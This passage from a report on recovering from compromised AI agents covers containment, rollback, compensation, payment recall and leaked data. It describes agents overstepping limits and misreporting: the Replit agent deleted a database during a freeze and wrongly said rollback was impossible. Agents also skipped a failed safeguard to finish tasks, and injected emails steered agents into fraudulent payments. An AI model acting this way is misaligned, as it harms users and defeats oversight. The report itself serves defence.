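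An affected agent has more contacts the longer it stays active. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) calculate the number of contacts by dividing the rate of handovers by the rate at which agents recover or someone quarantines them. An agent that passes on work twice an hour for three hours has six contacts. Isolating it after 90 minutes reduces that to three, which lowers R, the average number of agents each affected agent goes on to affect, from 1.8 to 0.9.

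Wu and colleagues also tested how readily an agent adopts harmful behaviour, using 20 tasks in a sealed environment. Agents either started the tasks normally or inherited a history in which another agent had already started on something prohibited. When agents with that history were told only to continue, they carried out the prohibited action in 40% to 95% of cases across four model set-ups, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. They also did so more often than agents asked directly for the same action, by 5 to 45 percentage points.

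Multiplying those percentages by the number of contacts would not give R, because the researchers produced the histories with a deliberately weakened model, inserted them by hand, and didn't test whether an affected agent would pass the behaviour on. The experiment does support isolating the affected agent's unfinished work along with the agent, because a healthy replacement may continue that work.

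R, the average number of agents that each affected agent goes on to affect, doesn't show how much agents differ. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which measured spread among agents that share their work, 43% of affected agents affected no others, while the top 20% caused 62% of the spread. The count included only agents affected at least about 20 steps before the end, so the difference wasn't just because some had too little time. Responders should therefore first screen the output of the most widely read agents. In the same study, R later fell below 1 as fewer unaffected agents remained, so a falling R doesn't prove that containment is working.

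Slow cleaning may not be enough when agents can be affected again. *AgentWorm* (2026) models a network in which each agent has five contacts per cycle and the operator cleans 5% of affected agents per cycle. The resulting ratio of spread to recovery is 21 to 32, and anything above 1 sustains an outbreak. By the same formula, cleaning half of the affected agents each cycle would lower the ratio to about 1.6 to 2.4, which would still leave between 36% and 58% of agents affected in the long run. The model assumes that all agents are equally well connected and that cleaning gives no lasting protection, so these figures are not forecasts for any real network, but they do support cutting connections before cleaning.

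Disconnecting agents also interrupts legitimate work. *INFA-Guard* (2026) tries to avoid this by keeping the network intact, replacing the agents it identifies as attackers and correcting the replies of agents that the attackers have misled. *PropGuard* (2026) looks for the agent through which the harmful content entered, cleans its state, and has the agents downstream repeat their work. Both methods depend on identifying the right agents, so a temporary disconnection is safer if the operator isn't confident which agents those are.

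### Limits to build in beforehand

| Limit | What it reduces | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partitions | Agents within reach | Ten separate groups of ten: at most 10 of 100 agents | Shared memory, accounts or networks join the groups |
| Rate limits | Contacts before isolation | One handover an hour instead of two: R falls from 1.8 to 0.9 | Nobody isolates the agent, so it has as many contacts later |
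| Delayed or staged release | Installations before discovery | A new version goes to 5% of customers on the first day | Urgent fixes arrive late |
| Checks at handover | Adoption | 15% adoption instead of 30%: R falls from 1.8 to 0.9 | The checker makes the same mistake as the recipient |

Partitions are the strongest of these if they actually block communication. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) surveys research in which network structure, routing rules and shared memory determine how fast a compromise spreads, and notes that shared memory makes rollback much harder. Wu and colleagues found that two supposedly separate containers, started with the default settings of the coding agent mini-SWE-agent, could communicate over a shared network. They passed three messages from one container to the other, and disabling the receiver's network blocked the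 transfer. The same attempt failed in Harbor, another tool, where each project had its own network. An operator can run this test in a few minutes.

A shared message board undoes a partition most thoroughly because each post reaches every agent. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) therefore counts each agent's contacts as the number of agents minus one. With 200 agents, even 1% adoption gives a reproduction number (R) of about 2 (199 × 0.01). Agents that all use the same model also tend to share weaknesses, so there are fewer resistant agents to slow the spread.

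Delays work best when the customer installing the package imposes them. A staged release by Cline would not have stopped version 2.3.0, since the outsider published it directly with a stolen token. A customer whose systems refused any package less than a day old would have avoided both that version and Anthropic's package. Such a customer needs to exempt urgent security fixes, preferably with a person approving each one.

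For effects on things other than software, the equivalent is a *staging buffer*, which holds outgoing actions until they pass a check. Shah and Kathrotia cite evidence that it reduces irreversible mistakes. They also recommend checking, when one agent hands over to another, that the receiving agent gets no permission the sender lacks. This check doesn't need a language model, so planted text can't change its result.

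*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes how damage spreads in financial markets when other participants respond correctly to false prices or news. An agent spreads damage in the same way when it pays the fraudster's account because the supplier database lists it. Checks for malicious instructions miss this because the message the agent receives contains nothing suspicious. The operator therefore needs a limit on the effect itself, such as an automatic halt when payments to newly changed accounts exceed a set total.

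## Reversing what an agent changed

Stopping an agent and tracing its effects leaves the harmful changes in place. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) names three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: that state was recorded in full, whoever carries out the recovery has the right to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. A supplier's entry in a company's own database can meet all three. A file of customer records fails the third condition once a stranger has opened it, because restoring a backup does not make the records private again.

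| Method | What it does | What it needs | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Replaces the current state with a saved copy | A copy from before the first harmful change | Little legitimate work has followed, or nobody can tell which changes are harmful |
| Inverse operations | Undo chosen changes one by one, latest first | The old value behind each change | Harmful and legitimate changes are mixed |
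| Compensation | Offsets an effect with a new action | A counter-action that the other system accepts | Other people have already seen the effect or acted on it |
| Delayed commitment | Holds an action so that someone can cancel it | A check that finishes during the hold | The business can afford to wait |

### Resetting the conversation

Many agent products let a user return to an earlier point in the conversation. This removes the later messages from the model's context, but it does not undo payments the agent made, emails it sent or database entries it created after that point.

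El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, conclude that a reset is enough if the agent has only read things since it left its task and the cause was a temporary error. If the cause is still there, such as a malicious email in the inbox, the agent will read it again after the reset, so it needs a warning. If the agent has written anything, somebody also has to repair what it wrote.

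Resetting only the conversation can make matters worse. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the model's context and the files in its workspace together before the model chooses each step. An agent that gets stuck picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note on what went wrong. The software then restores the files and the conversation, and adds the note. On 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, this raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. When the researchers restored the conversation but not the files, the two no longer matched, and only 43.9% of tasks succeeded, fewer than when the agent carried on without going back.

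In one task, an agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six deliberately damaged test files. An agent that continued from there recreated damaged files, but their contents differed from the originals. Starting from scratch restored the originals but discarded the agent's finished repairs, and all 26 such attempts failed. AgentRewind went back to the step just before the mistake and completed the task.

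The improvement was smaller on an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind also restores only workspace files, so it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. Its agents received feedback whenever they submitted unfinished work, but a support agent that emails 4,000 customer records to a stranger gets no comparable feedback.

The recovery system by El Hamraoui and colleagues works backwards from a suspected step, which another program has to supply. At each step, a small language model judges whether the action fitted the task, lists anything the agent wrote, and uses the documentation to decide whether those writes are reversible. On 40 simulated tasks, an injected instruction cut the agent's score for reaching its goals from 35.3% to zero, and the system brought it back to 27.5%. However, the injected tasks only required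 the agent to read data. The system can reset the agent automatically, but it passes the case to a person after any write, even a reversible one, so repairs are still manual.

Systems that can roll back an agent's changes are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of the 435 works it examined.

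### Restoring a snapshot: Replit, July 2025

Restoring a snapshot is the simplest remedy if the snapshot was taken before the harm and the agent could not alter it. Responders should also find out what the snapshot covers, using a source other than the agent.

The Replit agent deleted the database of Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr. According to Fortune (2025), he had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent later admitted running commands without permission. It also told him that a rollback could not restore the database because it had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin then reported, in posts reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked.

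The Stack points out that Replit's public quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverts. A responder should read the platform's documentation and try restoring the data to a separate copy before giving up on it.

The guide also warned that a rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, including people's own edits and the conversation with the agent. Responders should therefore save the current database and the conversation first, to preserve later work and evidence. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating development databases from production ones.

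### Eight writes by the agent, four by clerks

Suppose the accounts agent makes eight changes to the supplier database on Friday evening, and three of them help the fraudster. On Monday morning, before anyone notices the fraud, clerks make four more changes. The table gives only the last two digits of each bank account.

| No. | Author | Change | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Alder: new phone number | No |
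| 2 | Agent | Birch: account 11 becomes 77 | Yes |
| 3 | Agent | Cedar: corrected address | No |
| 4 | Agent | Alder: payment due in 14 days, not 30 | No |
| 5 | Agent | Birch: account 77 becomes 99 | Yes |
| 6 | Agent | Dale: new supplier | No |
| 7 | Agent | Birch: contact email becomes the fraudster's | Yes |
| 8 | Agent | Cedar: discount of 3%, not 2% | No |
| 9 | Clerk | Dale: tax number added | No |
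| 10 | Clerk | Elm: new supplier | No |
| 11 | Clerk | Birch: monthly payment set up to account 99 | Relies on write 5 |
| 12 | Clerk | Birch: contact email becomes the supplier's new address | No |

*Full rollback* restores a snapshot from before write 1. This removes the fraudster's details but also eight good changes (1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12), which somebody then has to re-enter.

*Selective undo* reverses only what is harmful or relies on something harmful:

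1. Leave write 7 alone. A clerk has already replaced the fraudster's email address, and restoring the old one would erase her correction.
2. Reverse write 5, so that account 99 becomes 77.
3. Reverse write 2, so that account 77 becomes 11, the genuine one.
4. Change the account in the monthly payment from 99 to 11.

All eight good changes survive. The order matters because reversing write 2 before write 5 would leave account 77 in place, and that account also belongs to the fraudster. *Transaction Log Based Application Error Recovery and Point In-Time Query* (2012) gives the general rule for databases: transactions that depend on each other must be undone in the reverse order of their completion.

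Each reversal should also have a condition, such as "change the account to 77 only if it is still 99". Waghmare and Sufi tested conditional reversals on a small database. The reversals restored the row the agent had changed and kept later edits to other rows. If somebody had since edited the same row, the reversals changed nothing, which is the right result for write 7.

Undoing an agent's edit to a text file requires a *three-way merge*, which compares the file before the edit, just after it, and now. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the whole file erased a colleague's later edit every time. The merge removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's if they were in separate paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, it left the file for a person to sort out. With code, when a colleague had committed after the agent, an instruction to remove the latest commit took the colleague's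 commit off the branch and left the agent's in place.

Selective undo can fail by missing a dependency. If nobody finds write 11, the company will pay the fraudster every month, even though the rest of the database looks clean. The database's log contains write 11 but usually doesn't show which screen the clerk copied the account number from. In this example, a search for "99" finds write 11. But if a clerk had shortened Birch's payment terms because the entry looked recently checked, there would be no copied value to search for.

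Database researchers have tried to find dependencies automatically. *Ultraverse* (2022) removes a malicious query from a database's history, using a record of which table columns each query read and wrote. Columns alone would flag too much here, since any later lookup of any supplier's account would seem to depend on write 5. *Design and Evaluation of A Data Partitioning-Based Intrusion Management Architecture* (2018) describes a system that briefly suspends other transactions while it assesses the damage, so that none of them uses a bad value.

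Full rollback is sometimes better than selective undo, even though it loses work. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* treats recovery as choosing both a safe state and how to reach it. If payments go out at noon and tracing the dependencies would take until evening, the accounts team could postpone the payments. If it can't, restoring the snapshot and re-entering eight changes is safer than an incomplete selective undo.

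### Finding the inverse of an action

If a log holds the old value, a change is easy to reverse by writing that value back. Reversing other actions requires knowing which call undoes each one. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal to use undo as a general safeguard for agents. They argue that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that would produce it, so an agent may act first if the user can undo the action or accept the worst outcome. To limit that outcome, GoEX gives the agent only the credentials its task requires. An agent asked to send a Slack message, for example, can't access the user's bank account.

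In GoEX, developers can list the inverse of each function themselves, or a language model can propose one. For databases and files, GoEX first tests the proposed inverse in a sealed container. For web services, it records whether each inverse worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong "at most once". Even one mistake can do serious harm. Deleting a Slack message reverses sending it, but if the deletion call takes a number of messages as an argument, a wrong number can delete other messages too. Patil and colleagues say that generated inverses have no guarantees, and recommend that developers write the list themselves when an application needs guarantees.

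Many actions have no inverse. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they classed 115 as irreversible and 31 as fully restorable. These are draft ratings, and when one of the two researchers reviewed a sample of 148 with an AI system's help, only 75 stayed the same. Most of the revised ratings moved towards "harder to undo". An operator should therefore check how reversible its own agent's tools are, ideally before granting access. *POLAR* (2026) automates a similar check. Before a call runs, it searches for a sequence of inverse actions, and it rejects the call if it can't find a good enough one.

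### Compensation and sagas

When an action has no inverse, a new action may still offset it. The standard way to organise this comes from Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*. A long database transaction can hold up everyone else who needs the same data. Garcia-Molina and Salem split it into shorter transactions T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect at once, and pair them with compensating transactions C₁, C₂ and so on. Either the whole sequence completes, or the system runs the compensations for whatever has already happened. If the process fails after step j, the full history is

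T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose the retailer's support agent is replacing a faulty kettle. It reserves a new one (T₁), credits the customer's delivery fee (T₂) and tries to book a courier (T₃). If the booking fails, the software cancels the credit (C₂) and then releases the kettle (C₁). This corrects the stock and credit records but doesn't fully restore the earlier state, because another customer may have seen "out of stock" in the meantime and bought a kettle elsewhere.

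The same pattern can cover an agent's whole task. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a task as one unit that commits only if it meets its conditions, and otherwise rolls back or compensates for its intermediate effects. Systems differ in who supplies the compensations. SagaLLM (2025) uses a language model to find them and fill in their arguments. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that the model may invent a compensation or its inputs. Developers therefore have good reason to write the compensations themselves for a process whose steps they know in advance, like the kettle replacement. A model's suggestion is more useful for an unforeseen action, provided a person checks it before it runs.

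A compensation can also fail halfway. The system should keep a list of completed compensations so that a retry doesn't cancel the same credit twice.

### Holding an action before it takes effect

*Delayed commitment* means holding an action for a period in which someone can cancel it, which is easier than reversing it afterwards. If the retailer's mail server holds large attachments for 15 minutes, and its alert about an unusual file reaches a person within five, that person can cancel the email before the customer records leave. A 15-minute hold would not help with the invoice if nobody looks until Monday.

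Holding external actions before release delays the task. If the support agent takes six external actions and the software holds each for 15 minutes before the next begins, the task takes an hour and a half longer. Holding all six together adds only 15 minutes. *Cordon* (2026) takes this approach. It makes local changes that it can roll back, queues external actions, and then checks the complete set against its rules. If the set passes, it releases the queued actions. Otherwise it blocks them and undoes the local changes. Checking the whole set can also reveal a harmful combination of steps that look harmless alone. Queuing does not work when a later step needs a real response from outside, such as a courier's tracking number.

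GoEX offers delayed commitment for databases by keeping a transaction open until the user confirms it. Unlike a generated inverse, this guarantees that the change can be undone. But if the agent's transaction stays open for 20 minutes, a clerk may have to wait that long to edit the same supplier, the kind of delay that sagas were invented to avoid. Holding an action for confirmation therefore suits actions that are hard to reverse and not urgent, such as paying a newly changed account, better than routine edits.

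### Restarting without repeating a payment

Recovery can itself cause harm. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that successfully sends someone 500 dollars and then crashes. Its software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, the model requests the transfer again, and the recipient gets 1,000 dollars in total. In tests with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one.

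Banks and shops normally prevent this with an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request. The receiver stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of paying a second time. In the experiment, the bank checked for repeated identifiers, but the model had generated a new one after the restore, so the second payment looked like a separate transaction.

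The software around the model should therefore create the key, from facts that stay the same on a retry:

key = H(supplier number ‖ invoice number ‖ instalment number)

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins the values, as in the hash chain. However the model words its second request, the key for that invoice is the same. If the amount differs, the bank should return an error.

The receiver also has to support this. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that one protocol, ACP, requires a key for purchases through its ordinary web interface but not through its interface for agents' tools. Without a key, the operator has to search the receiver's records for the first payment before retrying.

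Agent frameworks, the software on which developers build agents, do not reliably prevent an agent from repeating actions when it resumes after an interruption. Khan (2026) tested five of them in *Resume Means Resume*. LangGraph did not repeat completed work after a pause for human approval, but did after a crash. CrewAI repeated completed steps, although its documentation rules this out. When several processes resumed the same paused action at once, every process carried it out in 36 of 40 test conditions.

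A restored agent may also get back an approval it has already used. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both attempts, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected it.

Before restarting the accounts agent, responders should compare its unfinished work with the bank's records and mark each payment as done, not done or unknown. The agent can then resume the payments that are not done. A person should resolve the unknown ones with the bank.

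### Keeping the safeguards during recovery

An agent that is blocked often tries another method, which may lack a safeguard that the first one had. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made tools fail during tasks that required a safeguard, such as a backup before an edit. When the failure affected the safeguard itself, agents continued without it in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when the failure was random. In 39 of those 50 runs, the agent still completed its task, so anyone checking only the result would have counted the run as a success.

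Telling the agent that a check has failed is not a reliable remedy. In 68 runs of a further experiment by Ma and colleagues, the agent received genuine notice of a failed check and still planned to continue unprotected. When the requirement was enforced at the point where the action takes effect, whichever tool or route the agent used, no agent got past a required protection in 576 runs. There were 97 violations in the 288 runs without enforcement. The researchers built both the tasks and the defence, so a real system may have routes that the enforcement doesn't cover.

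This matters most when an operator uses an agent for the repair. Suppose a recovery agent has to correct Birch's entry while the backup service is down. The agent may not follow an instruction to back up first, but the operator can set the database to reject all of that agent's changes until a fresh backup exists.

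## Recovering a payment the agent should not have approved

The company can correct the supplier's entry in its own database, but it can't on its own recall 48,000 euros from somebody else's bank account. Recovery depends on the receiving bank, the rules of the payment scheme, and how quickly the fraudster moves the money.

### Monday morning

When the clerk notices the fraud at nine on Monday, the bank may not have sent the money yet, because it treats an order for an ordinary euro transfer placed after the Friday cut-off as received on Monday. An instant transfer will have arrived on Friday evening.

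1. **09:00:** Hold every payment the company has not yet released.
2. **09:05:** Phone the bank's fraud team, using a number from the contract and not from a recent email. If the transfer is still pending, ask the bank to cancel it. If not, ask for a recall on grounds of fraud, and for a direct call to the recipient's bank.
3. **09:15:** Freeze the supplier's entry so that nobody can pay the new account or change the details again. Confirm the genuine account by phoning the supplier on a number that predates the fraud.
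4. **09:30:** Search all completed, scheduled and unreleased payments for the fraudster's account number, under every supplier's name. Then check the other accounts that changed recently, because a fraudster may use several.
5. **10:00:** Report the fraud to the police and give the bank the report number.
6. **By noon:** Tell the insurer, and tell the genuine supplier that its invoice is still unpaid.

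A colleague should cut off the agent at the same time. If the clerk is alone, she should call the bank before searching for other payments, since the money may be leaving the fraudster's account while she searches.

For US accounts, the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* advises victims to ask their bank for a recall or reversal and for a hold-harmless letter, which protects the other bank if it returns the money. Victims should then file a complaint, including the banking details, with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

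The reason given for a recall also affects who can agree to return the money. The European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025) describes two procedures for euro transfers. A *recall* covers fraud, duplicates and technical errors. A *request for recall by the originator* covers a wrong account number, a wrong amount, or no stated reason, and only the recipient can agree to it. In a recall, the recipient's bank can also agree if the law or its contract with the recipient allows this. A clerk who reports a fraud as a "wrong account number" may therefore need the fraudster's consent to recover the money.

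### What each payment method allows

Even a recall is only a request for refund, which the other bank may accept or refuse, and it involves a lot of manual work, according to the *SEPA Credit Transfer Reversal AOS Short Presentation* (2025) from CFONB, the French banking standards body. The payer's bank has 13 months to send a recall for fraud, but only ten banking days for a duplicate or technical error. The shorter limit matters when an agent repeats a genuine payment after a restart.

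The recipient's bank must answer within 15 banking days, counted from the day after it receives the recall. If the recall arrives on a Monday, the deadline is the Monday three weeks later, assuming no bank holidays. If the recipient doesn't respond by then, the bank has to send a refusal, so a fraudster can obstruct the recall by not replying.

The table compares this with other payment methods. The US entries follow Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code for wires and Nacha's rules for ACH, the US network for batch payments.

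| Payment | Remedy | Time limit | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary euro transfer | Recall for fraud | 13 months | The recipient refuses or the money is gone |
| Instant euro transfer | The same recall | 13 months | The money arrives within seconds |
| US wire | Cancellation | Before the receiving bank accepts the order | Afterwards, that bank must agree |
| US ACH credit | Reversal of certain errors, or a request to return the money | Five banking days for a reversal | The recipient's bank may decline a request, or find an empty account |
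| Euro direct debit, core scheme | Refund from the payer's own bank | Eight weeks without a reason, 13 months if unauthorised | The separate business scheme gives no refund for authorised debits |
| US ACH debit from a company account | Return as unauthorised | About two banking days | The company must check its account daily |
| Card | Dispute through the card issuer | Usually 120 days | The payer needs a recognised ground, such as undelivered goods |

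Direct debits and cards give the payer the most protection, because the payer's own bank can start the refund without asking the recipient. Invoice fraudsters tend to ask for transfers, which give the least protection.

Instant transfers make recovery harder. Under the 2025 rules, the payer's bank should get an answer within five seconds, according to Mambu's *EPC 2025 SEPA Rulebook Updates*. Euro-area providers have had to support these transfers since 9 October 2025. An operator can avoid much of the risk by having the agent use ordinary transfers for any recently changed account and holding them until a person has checked them.

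Since the same date, euro-area banks have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account before a transfer. That check would probably have caught the false details if the fraudster's account was in a different name. But companies can opt out when they submit payments in batches, and an accounts department with 40 invoices an hour may well do so. A person also has to see the warning. If only the agent sees it, it may continue because an email said that finance had verified the account.

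### How much money comes back

It is unclear whether an agent has ever paid a fraudulent invoice outside a test. The incident database that ITWeb mentioned lists financial transactions by agents, but these may not include invoice fraud. The closest evidence comes from *business email compromise*, in which a fraudster impersonates a business contact or takes over the contact's mailbox to divert a payment made by a person.

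The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of this kind in 2025, with losses of 3.05 billion dollars, an average of about 123,000 dollars each. In some of these frauds, the fraudsters used AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports losses of more than 30 million dollars to schemes with AI-generated emails and cloned voices. These figures don't show how often AI agents approve false invoices.

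The FBI's Recovery Asset Team asks banks to freeze money stolen through several kinds of fraud, a process it calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain.

| 2025 | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| International | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

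(The international loss and percentage follow from subtracting the domestic figures from the totals.)

A typical victim should expect less than 58%. The team starts this process only in cases that meet its criteria, and it did so for 3,900 incidents, while email fraud alone led to 24,768 complaints. Even if all 679 million dollars had come from email fraud, that would be only about 22% of the losses reported for it. Total recovery could exceed 22%, because victims may recover some money through their banks without the FBI. But frozen money still has to be returned, which can take a court case.

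These totals don't show how the chance of recovery falls with each hour of delay, but individual cases illustrate why speed matters. In August 2025, homebuyers who had wired more than 449,000 dollars to a fraudster reported it to their bank, and their lawyers tried but failed to reach the recipient's bank. After they complained to IC3, the FBI team asked for a freeze, and the full amount was still in the account.

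In another case, a victim in Missouri sent over 1.3 million dollars to an account whose owner was also being scammed. The fraudster had told the owner to send a million dollars on to Hong Kong, so the team had to ask for freezes in two countries. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than six million dollars to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank queried the transfer, and the city's bank recalled it. Reporting a fraud can help later victims even when the first victim's money is gone.

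### Who bears the loss

If the recall fails, the company will want its bank to reimburse it. In most legal systems, whether the bank must do so depends first on whether the company *authorised* the payment, which is a narrower question than whether anyone at the company wanted it.

Under Article 4A, which US states have adopted, a business transfer order counts as the customer's in two cases. The first is when the customer authorised the order or is bound by it under the law of agency, the law on acting for someone else. The second is when the customer didn't authorise it but had agreed on a *security procedure* with the bank, such as a code or a call-back, and the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith.

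The customer can still shift the loss to the bank if it proves that the order did not come, directly or indirectly, from anyone it had entrusted with payments. It must also prove the same about anyone who got into its payment systems or obtained security information from a source it controlled.

The accounts agent fits the first test closely, because the company gave it access and the power to approve invoices, and it used both in the normal way. The company could argue that it never gave the agent authority to pay a stranger, but the bank would then rely on the security procedure. The exception would be hard to use, because the order came from the company's own system. How a court would treat the wording is less clear, because it refers to persons and an agent isn't one. The fraudster who wrote the email is a person, but a court would have to decide whether steering an agent with an email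 amounts to getting access to the company's systems.

The supplier's name on the payment order may not help either. Under Article 4A, the recipient's bank can generally rely on the account number alone unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank must refund the payer by the end of the following business day, according to the wording that the European Payments Council quotes. A 48,000-euro payment that the agent made with its own valid credentials would probably count as authorised, even if a hidden instruction in a fraudster's email had steered the agent, so the company could bear the loss. The company would have a much better claim to a refund if a thief had copied the agent's credentials and sent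 the order himself.

The bank has to prove that it authenticated a disputed payment, and its login record may not be enough to prove authorisation. But business contracts can waive this rule, so an operator should read its contract before giving an agent access. Under the directive, a bank that pays the account number it was given has executed the order correctly, though it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

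UK law uses a similar test of authorisation, but since October 2024 it has also required payment firms to reimburse many victims who were tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme protects only consumers, very small businesses and small charities. A shopkeeper who uses an agent may not be covered, because the scheme applies to customers whom a fraudster deceived, and it is debatable whether the shopkeeper was deceived if only the agent read the invoice.

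In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear instruction, even if a fraudster has deceived the customer. But a bank may have to make inquiries when somebody acting for a company appears to be defrauding that company. The court had human representatives in mind. A bank that sees an AI agent pay forty new accounts in an hour has good reason to ask questions, but it is unsettled whether the law requires it to.

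The company probably still owes the genuine supplier 48,000 euros. It can argue that the supplier's poorly protected mailbox caused the fraud, which is another reason to preserve the original email.

### What a signed mandate can prove

Several disputes above depend on what the user allowed the agent to do. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard created by Google, is meant to settle this with *mandates*, signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported AP2's launch. That article uses the original names, "intent mandate" and "cart mandate". Version 0.2 has a *checkout mandate* for the goods and a *payment mandate* for the money.

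Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, if the user is present, she sees the exact goods, price and payee on a screen that no language model controls, and approves both mandates there. If she will be absent, she approves *open* mandates in advance, which set limits and name the agent's public key. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs *closed* mandates for that purchase with its own key.

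Suppose a manager lets an agent buy chairs from one named shop, for at most 500 euros per order. The agent finds a chair for 480 euros, and the shop signs a description of the order. The agent's closed mandates contain a hash of that description, which ties the payment to this chair. The shop and the payment companies then use ordinary software to check the signatures and limits, and return signed receipts for the order and the payment.

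In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hashes and checks that the two mandates and two receipts belong together. The investigator can then establish what limits the manager approved, what the shop offered, which purchase the agent approved, and whether the shop and the payment processor accepted it. If the agent had paid 5,000 euros, the mandates would show that the agent exceeded the limit and that somebody had failed to check it. Unlike a delegated token, the mandates also record what the manager was willing to buy.

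The proof has several gaps:

- **Deception within the limits.** If planted text persuaded the agent to buy a useless chair for 480 euros, every signature is valid and every limit holds. The mandates don't show what the agent had read or why it chose that chair.
- **The user's signature.** In one version of AP2, the company that provides the agent signs on the user's behalf, after showing her the request. If she is in dispute with that company, its signature is weak evidence against her.
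- **The bank account.** A payee has an identifier, a name and an optional website, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, but no account number. A mandate limited to known suppliers would stop a payment to an unknown shop. It might not stop one to a known supplier whose bank details the fraudster had replaced elsewhere.
- **Repeated use.** The agent's software must not use one approval for overlapping purchases. Payment companies may reject such purchases, but the protocol doesn't require them to.

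The documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on limits to cap the damage. This is sensible, but the user sets those limits, and an accounts agent with a limit of 50,000 euros per invoice could still lose 48,000. AP2 wouldn't yet cover that payment, because the initial version supports methods such as cards, and support for bank transfers is still planned.

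AP2 also leaves the decision about who pays to others. It supplies evidence that a card network can use. PayPal says that accountability should rest with the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and not with the agent, but that doesn't settle which of the three is accountable. The specification doesn't set rules for resolving disputes or for how long anyone must keep the mandates, so an operator should store them in their original encoding, together with the receipts and the material the agent read.

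## When data has left: limiting its use and notifying those affected

A bank can return 48,000 euros because the money is in one account at a time, but the 4,000 customer records that the support agent emailed to a stranger are now in two places. The stranger can make more copies without the retailer knowing, and even if the stranger deletes the file, nobody can prove that no copy remains. The retailer can still make parts of the data useless to a thief and warn the affected customers.

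### Establishing which records left

The retailer first needs to know who is in the leaked file and what it contains about each person. Suppose the customer database covers 60,000 people, with bank details for 4,500 of them, and the leaked file covers 4,000 people, with bank details for 300.

If the action record lists the record numbers and columns in the attachment, the retailer can identify all 4,000 people and give the 300 an extra warning. But if the only entry is "sent customers.csv", nobody can tell who was in that afternoon's version, because staff export files under that name several times a week with different filters.

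| What the logs hold | What the retailer can establish | People to warn |
|---|---|---|
| Record numbers and columns | Who was in the file, and which details | 4,000, including 300 about bank details |
| The database query and its time | Nearly the same, by running the query on that day's backup | About 4,000 |
| File name and size | Roughly how many people, but not who | Up to 60,000 |
| File name only | Neither | Up to 60,000, including 4,500 about bank details |

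The file size helps only in estimating the number of records. A 1.2-megabyte attachment with about 300 bytes per record contains roughly 4,000 records, but they could belong to anyone in the database.

Warning too many people creates unnecessary work. If 2% of those warned phone the retailer and each call takes ten minutes, 4,000 warnings lead to about 13 hours of calls and 60,000 lead to 200 hours. Sending 60,000 warnings would also worry at least 56,000 people whose data never left.

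The email may not be the only leak, so responders should also search for other messages with the same attachment, copies in shared folders, and web requests that contained customer data.

### Making the leaked data less useful

Passwords and keys come first, because replacing them makes the leaked copies worthless. Responders should replace them in order of the access they give:

1. Keys that can create other keys, such as a cloud administrator's.
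2. Keys that can move money, publish software or read live customer data.
3. Customers' passwords, which each open one account. The retailer should also end any open sessions and tell customers to change the password wherever else they use it.
4. Keys to test systems, once somebody has confirmed that these contain no real data.

For the first two groups, it is usually better to disable the old key immediately and accept an outage. For test systems, staff can set up the new key before disabling the old one. In either case, they should then check that the old key no longer works.

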